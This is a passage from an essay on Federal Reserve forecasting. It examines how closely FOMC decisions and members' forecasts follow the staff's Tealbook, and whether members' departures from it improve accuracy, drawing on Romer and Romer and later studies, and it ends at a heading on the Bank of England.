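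Before the pandemic, the same households had been much less accurate than professionals, so policymakers in early 2021 had no reliable way of knowing that households would now be more accurate. To be useful, a second forecast has to be reasonably accurate and wrong at different times from the first. Professional forecasts meet the first condition but largely fail the second, while household surveys do the reverse. Policymakers could still have treated the growing gap between households and economists as a reason to question the baseline, without adopting the households' forecast.

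### Slow revision

The forecasts for 2021 rose repeatedly, each time by too little. A forecaster who habitually revises too little will usually need to revise again in the same direction, so members could easily improve on such a forecast by moving it further the same way.

San Francisco Fed economists Abdelrahman, Lansing and Oliveira tested the committee for this habit in *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024), using the SEP's inflation forecasts for 2012 to 2023. If members were making full use of new information, the amount by which they had already revised a forecast would not help predict its remaining error, but it did. Members generally lowered their forecasts from 2012 to 2020 and raised them from 2021 to 2023, both times by too little. Surveys show that professional forecasters also adjust too slowly.

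The sample covers twelve years but effectively only two episodes, a long stretch of low inflation and a short burst of high inflation. Almost any cautious forecaster would look slow afterwards in either one. The design of the SEP also contributes to this slowness, because participants normally assume interest rates that would bring inflation back to 2 percent. Their forecasts therefore start near 2 percent and move away only as the data force them to.

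There is less evidence that the staff are generally slow to revise their forecasts. Chang and Levinson studied the staff's roughly weekly internal forecasts from 2001 to 2011, and registered their tests in advance to avoid picking favorable results. They found that the staff should have revised their forecasts of current-quarter growth by about 52 percent more than they did, although the estimate was only marginally significant. The revisions were too small in forecasts made more than two weeks before an FOMC meeting. Chang and Levinson found no clear sign of this closer to the meeting, when the committee was about to use the forecast.

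For inflation, Chang and Levinson found weaker evidence of the opposite error, that the staff had revised too much. The staff may have learned from those years not to react to every surprise in the price data, which would have been the wrong lesson for 2021. Chang and Levinson also found that the stock market's reaction to economic news helped predict the staff's errors on growth, but not on inflation. This gives some support to Warsh's advice to watch financial markets, though not for forecasting inflation, which is where the staff went wrong in 2021.

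Correcting for slow revision would have helped only a little. Between March and July 2021, the staff raised their forecast by 0.9 points, from 2.2 to 3.1 percent. A member who suspected the staff of revising too slowly and added another half of that increase would have forecast about 3.6 percent, still a full point too low.

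## How far committee decisions follow the staff forecast

In 2021 the staff and the committee kept raising their inflation forecasts together, and both sets of forecasts stayed too low. If members rely on the staff forecast in the Tealbook to set interest rates, its errors carry over into policy. Economists have looked for this dependence in the committee's decisions, in members' own forecasts and in the policy options the staff write for each meeting.

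### Rate changes and the Greenbook

The best-known estimate is a by-product of *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (Romer and Romer, 2004), which studies how interest rate changes affect output and prices. Simply comparing the economy before and after a rate change is misleading, because the Federal Reserve tends to raise rates when it expects a strong economy, and the increase does not cause the strength that follows. Romer and Romer therefore needed rate changes that the committee had not made in response to the outlook.

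They read the records of FOMC meetings from 1969 to 1996 and worked out what change in the federal funds rate policymakers intended each time. They then ran a regression to find out how much of these changes the Greenbook could account for:

*intended rate change = constant + weighted sum of (rate before the meeting, staff forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment, latest revisions to the growth and inflation forecasts) + remainder*

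The Romers' equation explained about 28 percent of the variation in intended rate changes. They were interested in the unexplained part, which they called a monetary shock.

That figure could be low even if the committee depends on its staff, because the equation uses the same weights for 27 years and five chairs. Suppose the staff forecast 3 percent inflation on two occasions. One committee responds by raising the rate half a point, and a later one, which dislikes inflation more, raises it by a point and a half. An equation with a single set of weights might predict one point both times and miss by half a point each time, although both committees took the forecast as given. Svensson's division of labor allows this kind of change because it leaves value judgments to the committee.

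The forecast mattered less from 1979 to 1982. Stephen Axilrod, the Board's staff director for monetary policy under Paul Volcker, recalled in the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with Stephen H. Axilrod* (2008) that the committee then had one objective, getting inflation down, and pursued it by controlling bank reserves. He thought members cared less than usual about the forecast then, and he paid it little attention himself when he wrote up their options.

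The equation also leaves out much of what the staff told the committee. Croushore and van Norden, in *Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC*, found that the staff's forecasts of government finances could explain a significant part of the rate changes that the Romers had treated as unrelated to the outlook. Fusari (2023) estimated the spread and skew of likely outcomes around the staff's projections, added both measures to the Romers' regression, and found that skew mattered more. Members apparently responded to the balance of risks as well as to the central forecast, so 28 percent understates how closely their decisions followed the staff's view of the economy.

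### When members disagreed with the staff

In their later paper on the FOMC and its staff, Romer and Romer tested whether disagreements over the forecast could predict the unexplained rate changes. They had data for two meetings a year from 1979 to 1996. When the committee forecast one percentage point more inflation than the staff, the federal funds rate rose by about 0.3 points more than usual. When it forecast one point more unemployment, the rate fell by about 0.5 points more than usual. These estimates are imprecise, especially the one for inflation.

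Disagreements of a full point were rare, though. The standard deviation of the gap between the two forecasts was 0.28 points for inflation and 0.23 for unemployment. Multiplying these by the estimated effects gives about a tenth of a percentage point on the interest rate, less than half the quarter-point step the committee now usually takes. Forecast gaps for inflation, unemployment and growth together accounted for 17 percent of the variation in the unexplained changes.

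The Romers also read the transcripts of three meetings at which the committee's inflation forecast was unusually far from the staff's. In July 1979 Governor Henry Wallich said the committee might be underestimating inflation, and he wanted room to tighten if the dollar fell. The committee kept policy tight, although unemployment was high and members feared a recession. In February 1991 one member after another called the staff too optimistic about growth and expected less inflation than the staff did. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had talked to companies about their prices and concluded that interest rates might have to fall further as insurance. In February 1982 members also disagreed with the staff, but they seem to have raised the rate because the money supply had jumped the month before.

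*Risk Management in Monetary Policymaking* (Kliesen, 2023) describes how the committee raised its rate by three percentage points in the year from February 1994, even though inflation had been drifting down. Greenspan and his colleagues were regularly surprised that inflation did not rise by more than the forecasts suggested. They evidently acted on a view of inflation that did not come from the Greenbook.

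Committee members can overrule the staff when they feel strongly enough, so their agreement at other times is at least partly a choice. But the transcripts show only what members said at meetings, and a member who has absorbed the staff's view over several years may sincerely present it as their own.

### How close the forecasts are

For more recent years, Brookings compared the median forecast in the SEP with the staff forecast from 2007 to 2017, using 142 observations. The average gaps, ignoring their direction, were as follows, in percentage points:

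| Forecast for | Growth | Unemployment | Inflation | Core inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current year | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| One year later | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Two years later | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Three years later | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

These differences are small for forecasts of this kind. The two sets of forecasts were also almost equally accurate, and their errors were highly correlated.

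The committee's median inflation forecast was above the staff's 75 percent of the time and below it in only two of the 142 observations. Members also forecast higher unemployment than the staff 44 percent of the time and lower unemployment 25 percent of the time. If members had only copied the staff's numbers and rounded them, the median would have been above the staff forecast about as often as below it. This was nearly the case for growth, where the committee was higher 38 percent of the time and lower 43 percent.

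Part of the inflation gap could come from the design of the SEP, which pulls participants' forecasts toward 2 percent. Inflation was below 2 percent for most of that decade, so this pull would raise their forecasts relative to the staff's even if both agreed on how the economy works. But the minutes of the June 2023 meeting show a gap in the same direction when inflation was well above target. The staff expected 3.0 percent inflation for the year and the median participant expected 3.2 percent, whereas a pull toward 2 percent should have put participants below the staff. One meeting is weak evidence, but it suggests that participants had some lasting reason of their own to expect more inflation than the staff did.

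The committee can also make important decisions when its forecasts differ only slightly from the staff's. In December 2015 it raised its rate, which had been near zero for seven years. The median participant forecast 1.6 percent inflation for 2016 and the staff forecast 1.2 percent, while their forecasts for growth and unemployment were almost identical. Because the inflation target was 2 percent, the staff's lower forecast made a noticeably weaker case for raising the rate.

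Brookings measured how closely the committee's median matched the staff forecast, which is a poor guide to how many members followed it. If nine participants are half a point above the staff, nine are half a point below and one agrees, the median gap is zero.

### Who writes the options

The staff also draft the policy options the committee chooses from. This practice began as a way for the committee to control the manager of the trading desk at the New York Fed, who carried out its decisions. Axilrod recalled that around 1960 the FOMC would decide to make money "a little tighter" or "easier", which left the manager a lot of leeway to interpret the decision. Axilrod was told to turn some charts of bank reserves into something useful for policy. The result became the Bluebook, a staff document that defined what the committee meant by each possible decision. Since 2010 it has been the second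 part of the Tealbook.

The staff usually label the alternatives A, B and C, from the easiest policy to the tightest. In the June 2019 set published by the Federal Reserve Board, Alternative A cut the interest rate and ended the reduction of the Fed's bond holdings early. Alternative C kept the rate unchanged and repeated that the committee would be "patient". The staff pointed out that C implicitly discounted recent concerns about trade and other risks.

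A member choosing between A and C was therefore also choosing how seriously to take a trade dispute. In Svensson's scheme the staff would make that judgment, and the options would differ only in their effects on inflation and output. The actual alternatives let members express a different view of the economy, but only if the staff have drafted an alternative that reflects it.

The closest evidence on how often the committee adopts the middle alternative concerns how often it adopts the chair's proposal. Ellen Meade went through the transcripts for *The FOMC* (2005) and found that the committee nearly always adopted Greenspan's proposal unmodified. Members formally dissented 7.5 percent of the time, but in the discussion beforehand about 30 percent of the views on the short-term interest rate were in disagreement. Meade's finding does not show how much Greenspan's proposal owed to the staff.

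Even if the committee always chose Alternative B, the pattern would be hard to interpret, because the staff write the options with the committee's intentions in mind. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2019) for the October meeting offered a range of options for interest rates. In the December edition, all three alternatives left the rate unchanged. The staff explained that members had recently changed policy and had since indicated that another move was unlikely. The committee's December decision was therefore bound to match a staff draft, since the staff had based the drafts on what members had already indicated.

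The chair also works with the FOMC's secretariat to produce the agenda before each meeting, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Transcripts and other historical materials*. Drafting gives the staff influence over the wording and over which options look reasonable. But if the committee has already decided, the draft mostly records that decision in advance.

### The same news

Staff and committee members read the same employment reports, price indexes and newspapers, so they would agree much of the time even if they never spoke. If the same public news accounts for nine-tenths of the variation in each group's forecast, and each group's independent judgment accounts for the rest, the correlation between the two forecasts is 0.9. The staff forecast then "explains" 81 percent of the variation in the committee's, even though the committee has never seen it.

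This applies to interest rates too. The Romers' 28 percent measures how well the staff's forecasts account for rate changes, including changes that members would have made anyway after reading the news. For the reasons above, it understates how closely decisions moved with the staff's view, but it may overstate the staff's effect on them.

Cases in which someone can trace the forecast's influence are more useful. In 1968 Congress was about to raise taxes, and staff projections suggested that the increase would weaken the economy too much unless the Federal Reserve eased policy. By Axilrod's account, no Reserve Bank wanted to propose a lower discount rate, the rate at which the Federal Reserve lends to banks, until Daniel Brill, the research director, persuaded the Minneapolis Fed to do so. Six or eight months later the Federal Reserve had to reverse the cut because the economy had not slowed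 as projected. The Federal Reserve also had something like an agreement with the administration to ease if the tax increase passed, so the forecast was not the only cause, but Brill used it to get a decision that the policymakers had not been asking for.

The staff can also change how members think about the economy, which may matter more than any single forecast. Jared Enzler, who ran the Board's economic model, recalled in the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with Jared Enzler* (2013) that the Board was much slower than its staff to accept that an overheated economy causes lasting inflation. In the early 1980s Volcker ordered an elaborate staff presentation on the subject. Enzler thought it converted the whole Board to the view that unemployment would have to stay far above normal for a long time. A comparison of forecasts would record the later agreement between staff and Board without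 revealing where it came from. (Enzler was on the staff's side of this argument, so he may have overrated the presentation.)

### How chairs influence the staff

The staff who write the forecast work for the Board, which the chair leads. William McChesney Martin, chair from 1951 to 1970, at first did not let the staff present forecasts to the FOMC. They told the committee how the economy looked and described the future only in qualitative terms. Axilrod, a former staff member, remembered the excitement when Martin later changed his mind. He thought that by 2008, basing policy on projections gave the staff "an enormous amount of power", far more than he had ever had.

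Arthur Burns, who succeeded Martin in 1970, was an accomplished economist who used his temper partly to get his way. Soon after Burns arrived, Charles Partee, the Board's research chief, resisted something the new chairman wanted. According to Axilrod, Burns replied that he could bring in plenty of people from New York to do the job. Axilrod did not say that the dispute concerned a forecast. He also credited Burns with improving the staff's analysis, and described a staff that largely ran itself and promoted people on merit.

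The clearest case of someone keeping a number out of the forecast involves Partee himself. The Nixon administration controlled wages and prices from August 1971 to April 1974. Prices were rising much more slowly than the equation in Enzler's model predicted, so Enzler wrote Partee a memo concluding that the controls were holding prices down and that inflation might reach about 6 percent once the controls ended. Enzler recalled that Partee conceded this was possible but refused to include it in any forecast the Board would see. Inflation exceeded 10 percent in 1974, partly because of an oil shock.

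A modeler's forecast can fail to reach the Board without anyone threatening the research chief. Partee may have thought the Board would dislike the number, or he may have doubted an equation that was failing to predict current prices. Either way, Board members who took the forecast as given did not know that the staff's own modeler expected a burst of inflation. Axilrod, explaining why bank supervisors had been lenient, said that people who supervise work in any area are "very sensitive to what the leadership is going to think of them".

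The leadership could also influence the forecast through its policy assumptions. Enzler's group could not run its model on an assumed interest rate because the results became unstable. If the rate was slightly too low, the economy sped up and inflation rose, which lowered the inflation-adjusted interest rate and sped the economy up further. The group instead assumed a growth rate for the money supply. Others at the Board would ask how much money growth a planned path for interest rates would produce, then tell the group to put a lower figure in the forecast. This happened "forecast after forecast" in the 1970s, and the group's complaints did not stop it.

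The model therefore assumed a tighter policy than the Federal Reserve was going to follow, and it predicted too little output and inflation. Enzler and a colleague later reran it with the actual money growth, and the consistent underestimates disappeared. Enzler did not say who had chosen the low money growth figures, or say that Burns was involved. Anyone who relied on these forecasts was relying partly on the Federal Reserve's optimism about how firm it would be.

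This offers another explanation for the low inflation forecasts of the 1970s, which Capistrán attributed to a dislike of inflation below target. The forecasters may have had the wrong inputs. Wrong inputs also came from outside the Federal Reserve. Axilrod said that in the late 1960s the staff could not get good estimates of Vietnam War spending from the Budget Bureau or the Defense Department, and he thought their forecasts were too weak as a result.

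All of this evidence comes from interviews in which a few former officials recalled events decades later, and the Board warns that the interviews may contain errors. Another interview offers contrary evidence. James Kichline, research director from 1977 to 1987, said in the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with James L. Kichline* (2007) that the big improvements to the Greenbook in the 1970s came from the staff's own frustrations and not necessarily from pressure by the chair. He added that the research director was held accountable for the forecast. That accountability gives a director a strong reason to get the forecast right, but it may also make a director reluctant to show the Board an alarming number based on one equation.

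### Separating deference from shared information

To measure deference, a researcher needs a change in the staff forecast that did not come from news the members could see for themselves. Chang and Levinson's internal forecasts might provide one, because they include revisions that the staff made after sending out the Tealbook. A researcher could estimate:

*rate change = a + b × Tealbook forecast + c × staff revision since the Tealbook*

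Members who follow the economy for themselves should respond to the latest news as strongly as to older news, so *c* should be about as large as *b*. If they rely on the document they were sent, *c* should be close to zero. However, the staff brief the committee at the meeting and may mention their revisions, so even a deferential committee might respond to them. The sample is also small. The internal forecasts run from 2001 to 2011, but the interest rate was stuck near zero from the end of 2008, which leaves only about 64 scheduled meetings.

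An experiment would give better evidence, and the FOMC could easily run one. At some randomly chosen meetings, participants would submit their forecasts before receiving the Tealbook and again afterwards. Someone who expected 2.0 percent inflation, read a staff forecast of 3.0 and then submitted 2.8 would have given the staff forecast a weight of 0.8. If the experiment were run in all four projection rounds each year, the nineteen participants would produce 76 pairs of forecasts a year for each variable, though the pairs would not be independent because participants influence one another.

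A weight of 0.8 might be sensible if the staff's forecasts are accurate. The staff could test whether members were responding to their evidence or their authority by giving half of the participants, again chosen at random, the data and reasoning without the final number. If those participants moved much less than the others, the others were responding to the number itself.

Researchers could test for the chair's influence on the staff forecast by comparing an early version with the one in the Tealbook. The staff would deposit the early version, dated, with the secretariat before discussing it with the chair or any other member, along with the policy path they would have assumed on their own. If the forecast regularly moved toward the chair's known views between the two versions, and new data could not explain the changes, members who deferred to the staff would partly have been deferring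 to the chair.

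## Whether policymakers do better when they depart from the staff

FOMC members read the staff forecast before they write their own, so a member who departs from it presumably thinks the staff are wrong about something. If members are usually right when they depart, the committee gains by letting them argue about the outlook. If not, they would forecast better by copying the staff's numbers. Romer and Romer tested this on the committee's forecasts from July 1979 to July 2001, and most later work on the question responds to their results.

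### What the departures added

The Romers estimated which weights on the two forecasts would have best predicted the outcome. The figures in parentheses are standard errors. The range within two standard errors of an estimate should contain the true weight about 95 percent of the time.

| | Weight on staff | Weight on committee | Mean squared error, staff | Mean squared error, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
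| Inflation | 1.10 (0.39) | −0.10 (0.37) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 (0.38) | −0.03 (0.40) | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 (0.49) | 0.63 (0.52) | 2.10 | 1.99 |

By these estimates, someone with both forecasts of inflation and unemployment should have used the staff's and ignored the committee's. For growth, the committee's forecast had the larger weight, but neither weight was statistically significant.

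Only the difference in accuracy on inflation was too large to put down to chance, and even that was modest. The typical miss was 0.84 percentage points for the staff and 0.94 for the committee. Both groups predicted too much inflation over these years, by an average of 0.25 points for the staff and 0.38 for the committee. This difference in bias explains nearly half of the gap in mean squared error. The squares of the two averages are about 0.06 and 0.14, a difference of 0.08 out of a total gap of 0.18.

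The inflation estimate has a standard error of 0.37, so the committee's true weight could be as low as −0.8 or as high as 0.6. At 0.6, the committee's forecast would be well worth reading. But if members had made the best use of the staff forecast, the committee's weight would have been one, and the estimates rule that out.

The Romers also used a method that gives less influence to the kinds of forecast that tend to have larger errors. For inflation, the estimated weights were 1.40 on the staff forecast and −0.38 on the committee's, each with a standard error of 0.25. These estimates leave hardly any room for the committee to have added useful information. For unemployment, the committee's weight rose slightly, to 0.17.

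### Growth after 1991

The picture changes when the record is split in half:

| | Staff, 1979–1990 | Committee, 1979–1990 | Staff, 1991–2001 | Committee, 1991–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.54 | −0.54 | 0.84 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 1.59 | −0.66 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Growth | 0.86 | −0.03 | −0.81 | 1.74 |

Of the committee's six weights, only the one for growth after 1991, at 1.74, is clearly different from zero. If the staff forecast 2 percent growth and the committee forecast 2.5, the best prediction using the post-1991 weights is about 0.9 points higher than if both had forecast 2 percent. Members were departing from the staff in the right direction but should have gone further.

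The Romers had wondered whether members' forecasts would improve as more economists and professional forecasters joined the committee. That may have happened, but the staff's growth forecasts were also unusually poor in those years, as D'Agostino and Whelan found, so almost any sensible second opinion would have helped.

Luck is another possibility. Each half of the record has only about 34 forecasts per variable, and with six weights to test, the chance that at least one would look significant by accident is roughly one in four. Leaving out just one forecast, the committee's July 1981 forecast for the following year, also moves the growth result for the whole period strongly in the committee's favor, though it hardly changes the inflation result.

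### Acting on a disagreement

Committee members seem to have acted on their own forecasts, so bad forecasts could have done harm. The Romers estimated that the interest rate rose by about an extra 0.3 percentage points for each point by which the committee's inflation forecast exceeded the staff's. The standard error was 0.20, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 0.7. The estimated rise was similar when the committee forecast one point more growth than the staff, and that estimate was a little more precise.

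The Romers concluded that members may have been acting on information of little or negative value. This is a fair worry about inflation, though even a disagreement of 0.8 points, larger than any they plotted, would have changed the interest rate by only about a quarter of a point. The worry applies less to growth, because if members' departures from the staff's growth forecasts were informative after 1991, a committee that changed the rate in response to them was acting on good information.

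The Romers also noted who came closer on inflation at the three meetings whose transcripts they read:

- **July 1979.** The committee expected more inflation than the staff, and the staff were closer. Robert Mayo, president of the Chicago Fed, had called the staff forecast reasonable but expected both less growth and more inflation.
- **February 1982.** The committee again expected more inflation, and the staff were again closer, though the disagreement may not have had much to do with that decision.
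- **February 1991.** The committee expected less inflation than the staff, and this time the committee was closer. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, had called the staff forecast "on the rosy side" and said he would rather provide too much stimulus than too little.

The staff were closer at two of the three meetings, which fits the Romers' statistical results. However, members were right in February 1991, when they overruled the staff most openly. Three meetings are too few to support a conclusion, especially since the Romers picked them because the interest rate had moved in the direction the disagreement would suggest.

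### The reanalysis

Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, reexamined the same 68 forecasts and objected to the Romers' harsh verdict. The staff and committee forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 for inflation and unemployment and 0.97 for growth. The staff did better on inflation and the committee on growth, while neither was clearly better on unemployment. Franses and colleagues described the two sets of forecasts as "equally good or equally bad".

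They also argued that the published committee forecast is a noisy measure of what members know, which makes the ordinary regression unreliable. To correct for this, they used instrumental variables, predicting the forecasts from earlier inflation, unemployment and growth. For inflation, this gave weights of 4.77 on the staff and −3.64 on the committee. Taken literally, if the committee's forecast rises by 0.2 points and the staff's stays the same, predicted inflation should fall by 0.7 points. These weights are unsuitable for forecasting because the two forecasts are too alike for the procedure to separate their effects, but the result still favors the staff.

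Franses and colleagues tested for expertise by checking whether the committee's forecast could be predicted from the staff's alone. Other information, including the committee's own previous forecast, improved the prediction significantly, so they concluded that the committee has expertise. But the test shows only that members used something besides the staff forecast, which the Romers never denied. A member who added half a point to the staff forecast whenever unemployment had been high would pass, even if doing so made every forecast worse. The committee's previous forecast had a weight of between 0.32 and 0.38 for all three variables, so some of what the test counts as expertise may be reluctance to change an earlier forecast.

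They also dismissed the Romers' test of interest rates, arguing that its equation could be derived from the forecasting equation only under implausible assumptions. But neither equation needs to follow from the other, because the forecasting equation predicts inflation, unemployment or growth, while the interest-rate equation predicts what the committee did with its interest rate.

### What the midpoint hides

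Franses and colleagues were right that the committee's forecast is a noisy measure, partly because of how researchers construct it. They use the midpoint of the published range, which excludes the three highest and three lowest forecasts. The midpoint is therefore the average of just two people's forecasts, the fourth highest and the fourth lowest.

If fifteen of nineteen participants expect 2 percent inflation and four expect 3 percent, the published range is 2 to 3 percent and the midpoint is 2.5, which nobody forecast. The average forecast is 2.2.

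The early figures are less reliable because the reports up to July 1982 gave only one range for each variable, and it was not always clear whether extreme forecasts had been left out. The first two reports seem to have covered only the Board, without the Reserve Bank presidents. These problems, which the Romers disclose in their appendix, affect 11 of the 68 forecasts for each variable, including the ones from July 1979 and February 1982 and the influential one from July 1981.

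Noise of this kind pulls the committee's estimated weight toward zero. If the midpoint for inflation differed from members' real collective view by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about half of the variance in the gap between committee and staff forecasts (standard deviation 0.28) would be noise, and the estimated weight would be roughly half the true one. Noise could therefore hide a useful contribution from the committee's unemployment forecasts, but it cannot easily explain the negative weight on its inflation forecasts.

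Forecasts by individual members avoid the problem, but they go back only to 1992 and are published after a ten-year delay. *Do FOMC forecasts add value to staff forecasts?* (2013) compared Reserve Bank presidents with the Board's governors and found that the presidents tended to forecast higher inflation, higher growth and lower unemployment. A midpoint blends these views, so it could make the committee's forecasts look uninformative even if one group's forecasts added information to the staff's.

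### Later years and bad times

Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers improved on the staff's forecasts in the years after the Romers' data ended. They also found that policymakers added more when economic conditions were unfavorable or uncertain.

Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *The FOMC versus the Staff: Do Policymakers Add Value in Their Tales?*, extended the Romers' regressions to 2017:

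| | Staff, 1979–2001 | Committee, 1979–2001 | Staff, 1979–2017 | Committee, 1979–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

The staff's inflation forecast still has the larger weight, and it is the only weight for 1979–2017 clearly different from zero. For unemployment, much of the weight has shifted to the committee's forecast. Since the longer period includes all the earlier forecasts, the committee's weight must be considerably larger in the newer ones than these averages suggest.

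It is harder to say whether bad times explain the improvement, because Binder and Wetzel's data ran to 2012 and the financial crisis and its aftermath dominated the most recent years. The results would look much the same whether the committee had become better at forecasting or had always been better in a crisis. The second explanation is plausible because Reserve Bank presidents talk to businesses in their districts, which in a sudden downturn may know about canceled orders and layoffs before the official statistics show them.

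Filippou and colleagues looked for a committee advantage in bad times by estimating the weights for different parts of the range of outcomes instead of for the average. For unusually high unemployment, the committee's forecast had a weight of 0.94 and the staff's had none, which they saw as a sign that the committee was alert to danger. But the committee's weight was nearly as high for unusually low unemployment, at 0.92, so its advantage was hardly specific to bad times.

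They also counted how often members mentioned risk in the transcripts of 77 meetings, and how often the staff did in the matching documents. When members talked about risk more, growth tended to be lower and unemployment higher than the numerical forecasts implied. Adding the measures for both the committee and the staff raised the share of the variation in unemployment that the regression explained from 68 to 76 percent. The gain for inflation was negligible.

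If this holds up, members share some knowledge in discussion that they leave out of their numerical forecasts, and a committee that stopped debating the outlook would lose it. But Filippou and colleagues tried many ways of measuring the text and fitted them to outcomes that had already happened. A better test would fix the measure now and apply it to transcripts the Federal Reserve has yet to release.

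### Where the departures come from

On inflation, where members' departures did the most harm, two studies suggest that the departures did not come from private insight into the economy.

In *Do central banks' forecasts take into account public opinion and views?*, Nunes (2013) compared the committee's forecasts with those of the White House and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. On average, the committee's inflation forecast was between the staff's and the public ones. In the sample he matched to the survey, the staff forecast 3.97 percent inflation, the committee 4.09 and private forecasters 4.29, while actual inflation averaged 3.74. Knowing only whether private forecasters were above or below the staff, Nunes could correctly predict whether the committee would be above or below the staff about 75 percent of the time for inflation and 84 percent of the time for unemployment.

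For inflation, this meant moving away from the staff's forecast toward less accurate private ones. The mean squared error was 0.67 for the staff, 0.82 for the committee and 1.36 for private forecasters. Nunes concluded that members gave public views more weight than accuracy justified. He pointed out that the committee's forecast goes to Congress and the press right away, while the staff's remains secret for years. Members who have to defend a forecast in public may prefer one that is close to everyone else's.

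Members may also have been relying on their memories. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, worked out what each FOMC member since 1951 would have forecast if he or she had learned about inflation only by living through it. The formula is:

*experience-based forecast = long-run average + persistence × (current inflation − long-run average)*

Persistence measures how slowly inflation returns to its average. Malmendier and colleagues estimated both numbers for each member from inflation during that member's lifetime.

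Suppose inflation is 2 percent and the staff expect it to stay there. One member has experienced average inflation of 3.8 percent as an adult and another 2.5 percent, the figures The New York Times gave in 2014 for Reserve Bank presidents Charles Plosser and Narayana Kocherlakota. If persistence is 0.5, their experience-based forecasts are 2.9 and 2.25 percent. Malmendier and colleagues found that members gave such forecasts a weight of about 37 percent in the inflation forecasts they submitted. If both give the remaining weight to the staff's Tealbook forecast, the first member submits 2.33 percent and the second 2.09 percent.

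Experience also helped predict votes. Malmendier and colleagues compared members at the same meeting, who had the same staff forecast and the same news. Their experience-based forecasts typically differed by only about 0.1 points, because most members were of similar ages. Yet a member whose forecast was 0.1 points higher was about a third more likely than usual to dissent for tighter policy, and about a third less likely to dissent for looser policy. Such members also sounded slightly more worried about inflation in their speeches.

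From 1987 to 2007, the committee also set a higher interest rate than the staff forecast implied when members' experience pointed to more inflation. Experience had roughly a quarter as much weight as expected inflation in these decisions. This estimate is less secure than the one for votes, because it comes from only 80 quarters and depends on choosing the right formula for how the committee normally sets rates. The version published in 2021 still reported the findings on forecasts, votes, speeches and the interest rate.

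Memory would explain why members' inflation forecasts were too high in the Romers' data. Inflation fell for much of the period from 1979 to 2001, and people who had lived through the 1970s would have been slow to believe it. Memory could also explain why the committee's median inflation forecast was so often above the staff's from 2007 to 2017, as Brookings found. Because private forecasters and White House economists had lived through the same inflation, shared memories could produce some of the pattern that Nunes attributes to public opinion.

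The Romers' inflation result is less general than it looks because they tested it mostly while inflation was falling. A tendency to forecast high inflation hurts accuracy in such periods and helps when inflation is rising, as it would have in 2021. But a member who is right for that reason has not noticed anything the staff missed, since the staff can also study the 1970s. The same habit will make the member's forecasts less accurate when inflation falls again.

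### Accuracy and good policy

Some departures may look worse than they were because the committee acted on them. If members expect high inflation and raise the rate to prevent it, inflation may end up close to the staff's lower forecast. This probably had little effect on the Romers' results. A disagreement of one point moved the rate by only about 0.3 points, and rate changes take a year or so to have much effect on inflation. Of the 68 forecasts for each variable, 45 extended no further than the end of the current year.

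A committee can forecast badly and still choose well, as Ellison and Sargent argued in their defense of planning for a worse case. In July 1979 the committee expected too much inflation and kept policy tight. The staff had the better forecast, but inflation was high, and within three months the committee, under Paul Volcker, had begun to tighten far more. Few economists would now say the committee worried too much about inflation that summer.

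Whether members' memories improved their interest rate decisions also depends on what the right rate was. Malmendier and colleagues roughly estimated that the rate would often have been half a percentage point to a full point lower in the 2000s if members had relied only on the staff's inflation forecast. The higher rates were an improvement if the Federal Reserve was keeping rates too low before the 2008 financial crisis, but not if policy was about right or too tight.

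The Romers also tested only part of what they wanted members to leave to the staff. Members judge both where the economy is heading and what a rate change would do, and Howes and colleagues found that they disagreed mostly about the effects of a rate change. The Romers' data contain one committee forecast and one staff forecast for each date, but no forecasts of what would have happened at a different interest rate. Members could be poor at forecasting next year's inflation but good at judging how many jobs a rate increase would eliminate, or the reverse, and the Romers could not have detected this from their data.

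## Giving committee members their own analysts

A member who thinks the staff have misjudged the economy, or the effect of a rate change, can rarely check alone, because checking means getting the data, rerunning the calculation with a different assumption and writing up the result before the vote. At the Federal Reserve, twelve of the nineteen participants lead institutions with their own economists. The Bank of England assigned analysts to the outside members of its committee in 1999. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) lets outside members put questions to its main staff but has not given them a separate staff.

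### The Reserve Banks' economists

Each of the twelve Reserve Banks has a research department that answers to the bank's president, not to the Board's chair. Its economists build their own models, publish their own research and brief the president before FOMC meetings. A president can therefore bring a complete alternative to the Tealbook forecast and argue from it in the go-around, where the other participants hear it before the vote.

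Federal Reserve governors have no analysts of their own. They rely on the Board staff, who also write the Tealbook, so a governor who doubts the forecast has to ask the people who wrote it to check it for faults. Governors do see a lot of the staff. When Kohn (2000) compared the Federal Reserve with the Bank of England in *Report to the Non-Executive Directors of the Court*, the staff briefed the Board every week on new data.

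The presidents' independence has limits too. They read the Tealbook before they settle their own forecasts, and the Board has to approve their appointments. Warsh thought the presidents' economists used models much like the Board's.

Presidents have dissented far more often than governors. For almost nineteen years after September 2005, no governor voted against an FOMC decision. Presidents did so dozens of times, and Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed dissented at all eight scheduled meetings in 2010. Their research departments may not be the reason, since presidents also run their own institutions and owe their jobs mainly to their own directors. Governors can dissent without separate analysts. Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller did so together in July 2025, supported by the same Board staff as before.

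A dissent can also rest on poor analysis, and the evidence on accuracy is discouraging. Most participants already had a research department in the years the Romers tested, yet the committee's inflation forecasts added no useful information to the staff's. The Romers used the midpoint of participants' forecasts, however, which could have hidden the work of one or two very good departments. Members' individual forecasts would allow a fairer test. A researcher could estimate how much weight each president's forecast deserved alongside the Tealbook's, then check whether that weight was higher for presidents with the largest research departments or the most unusual models.

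### Two economists each at the Bank of England

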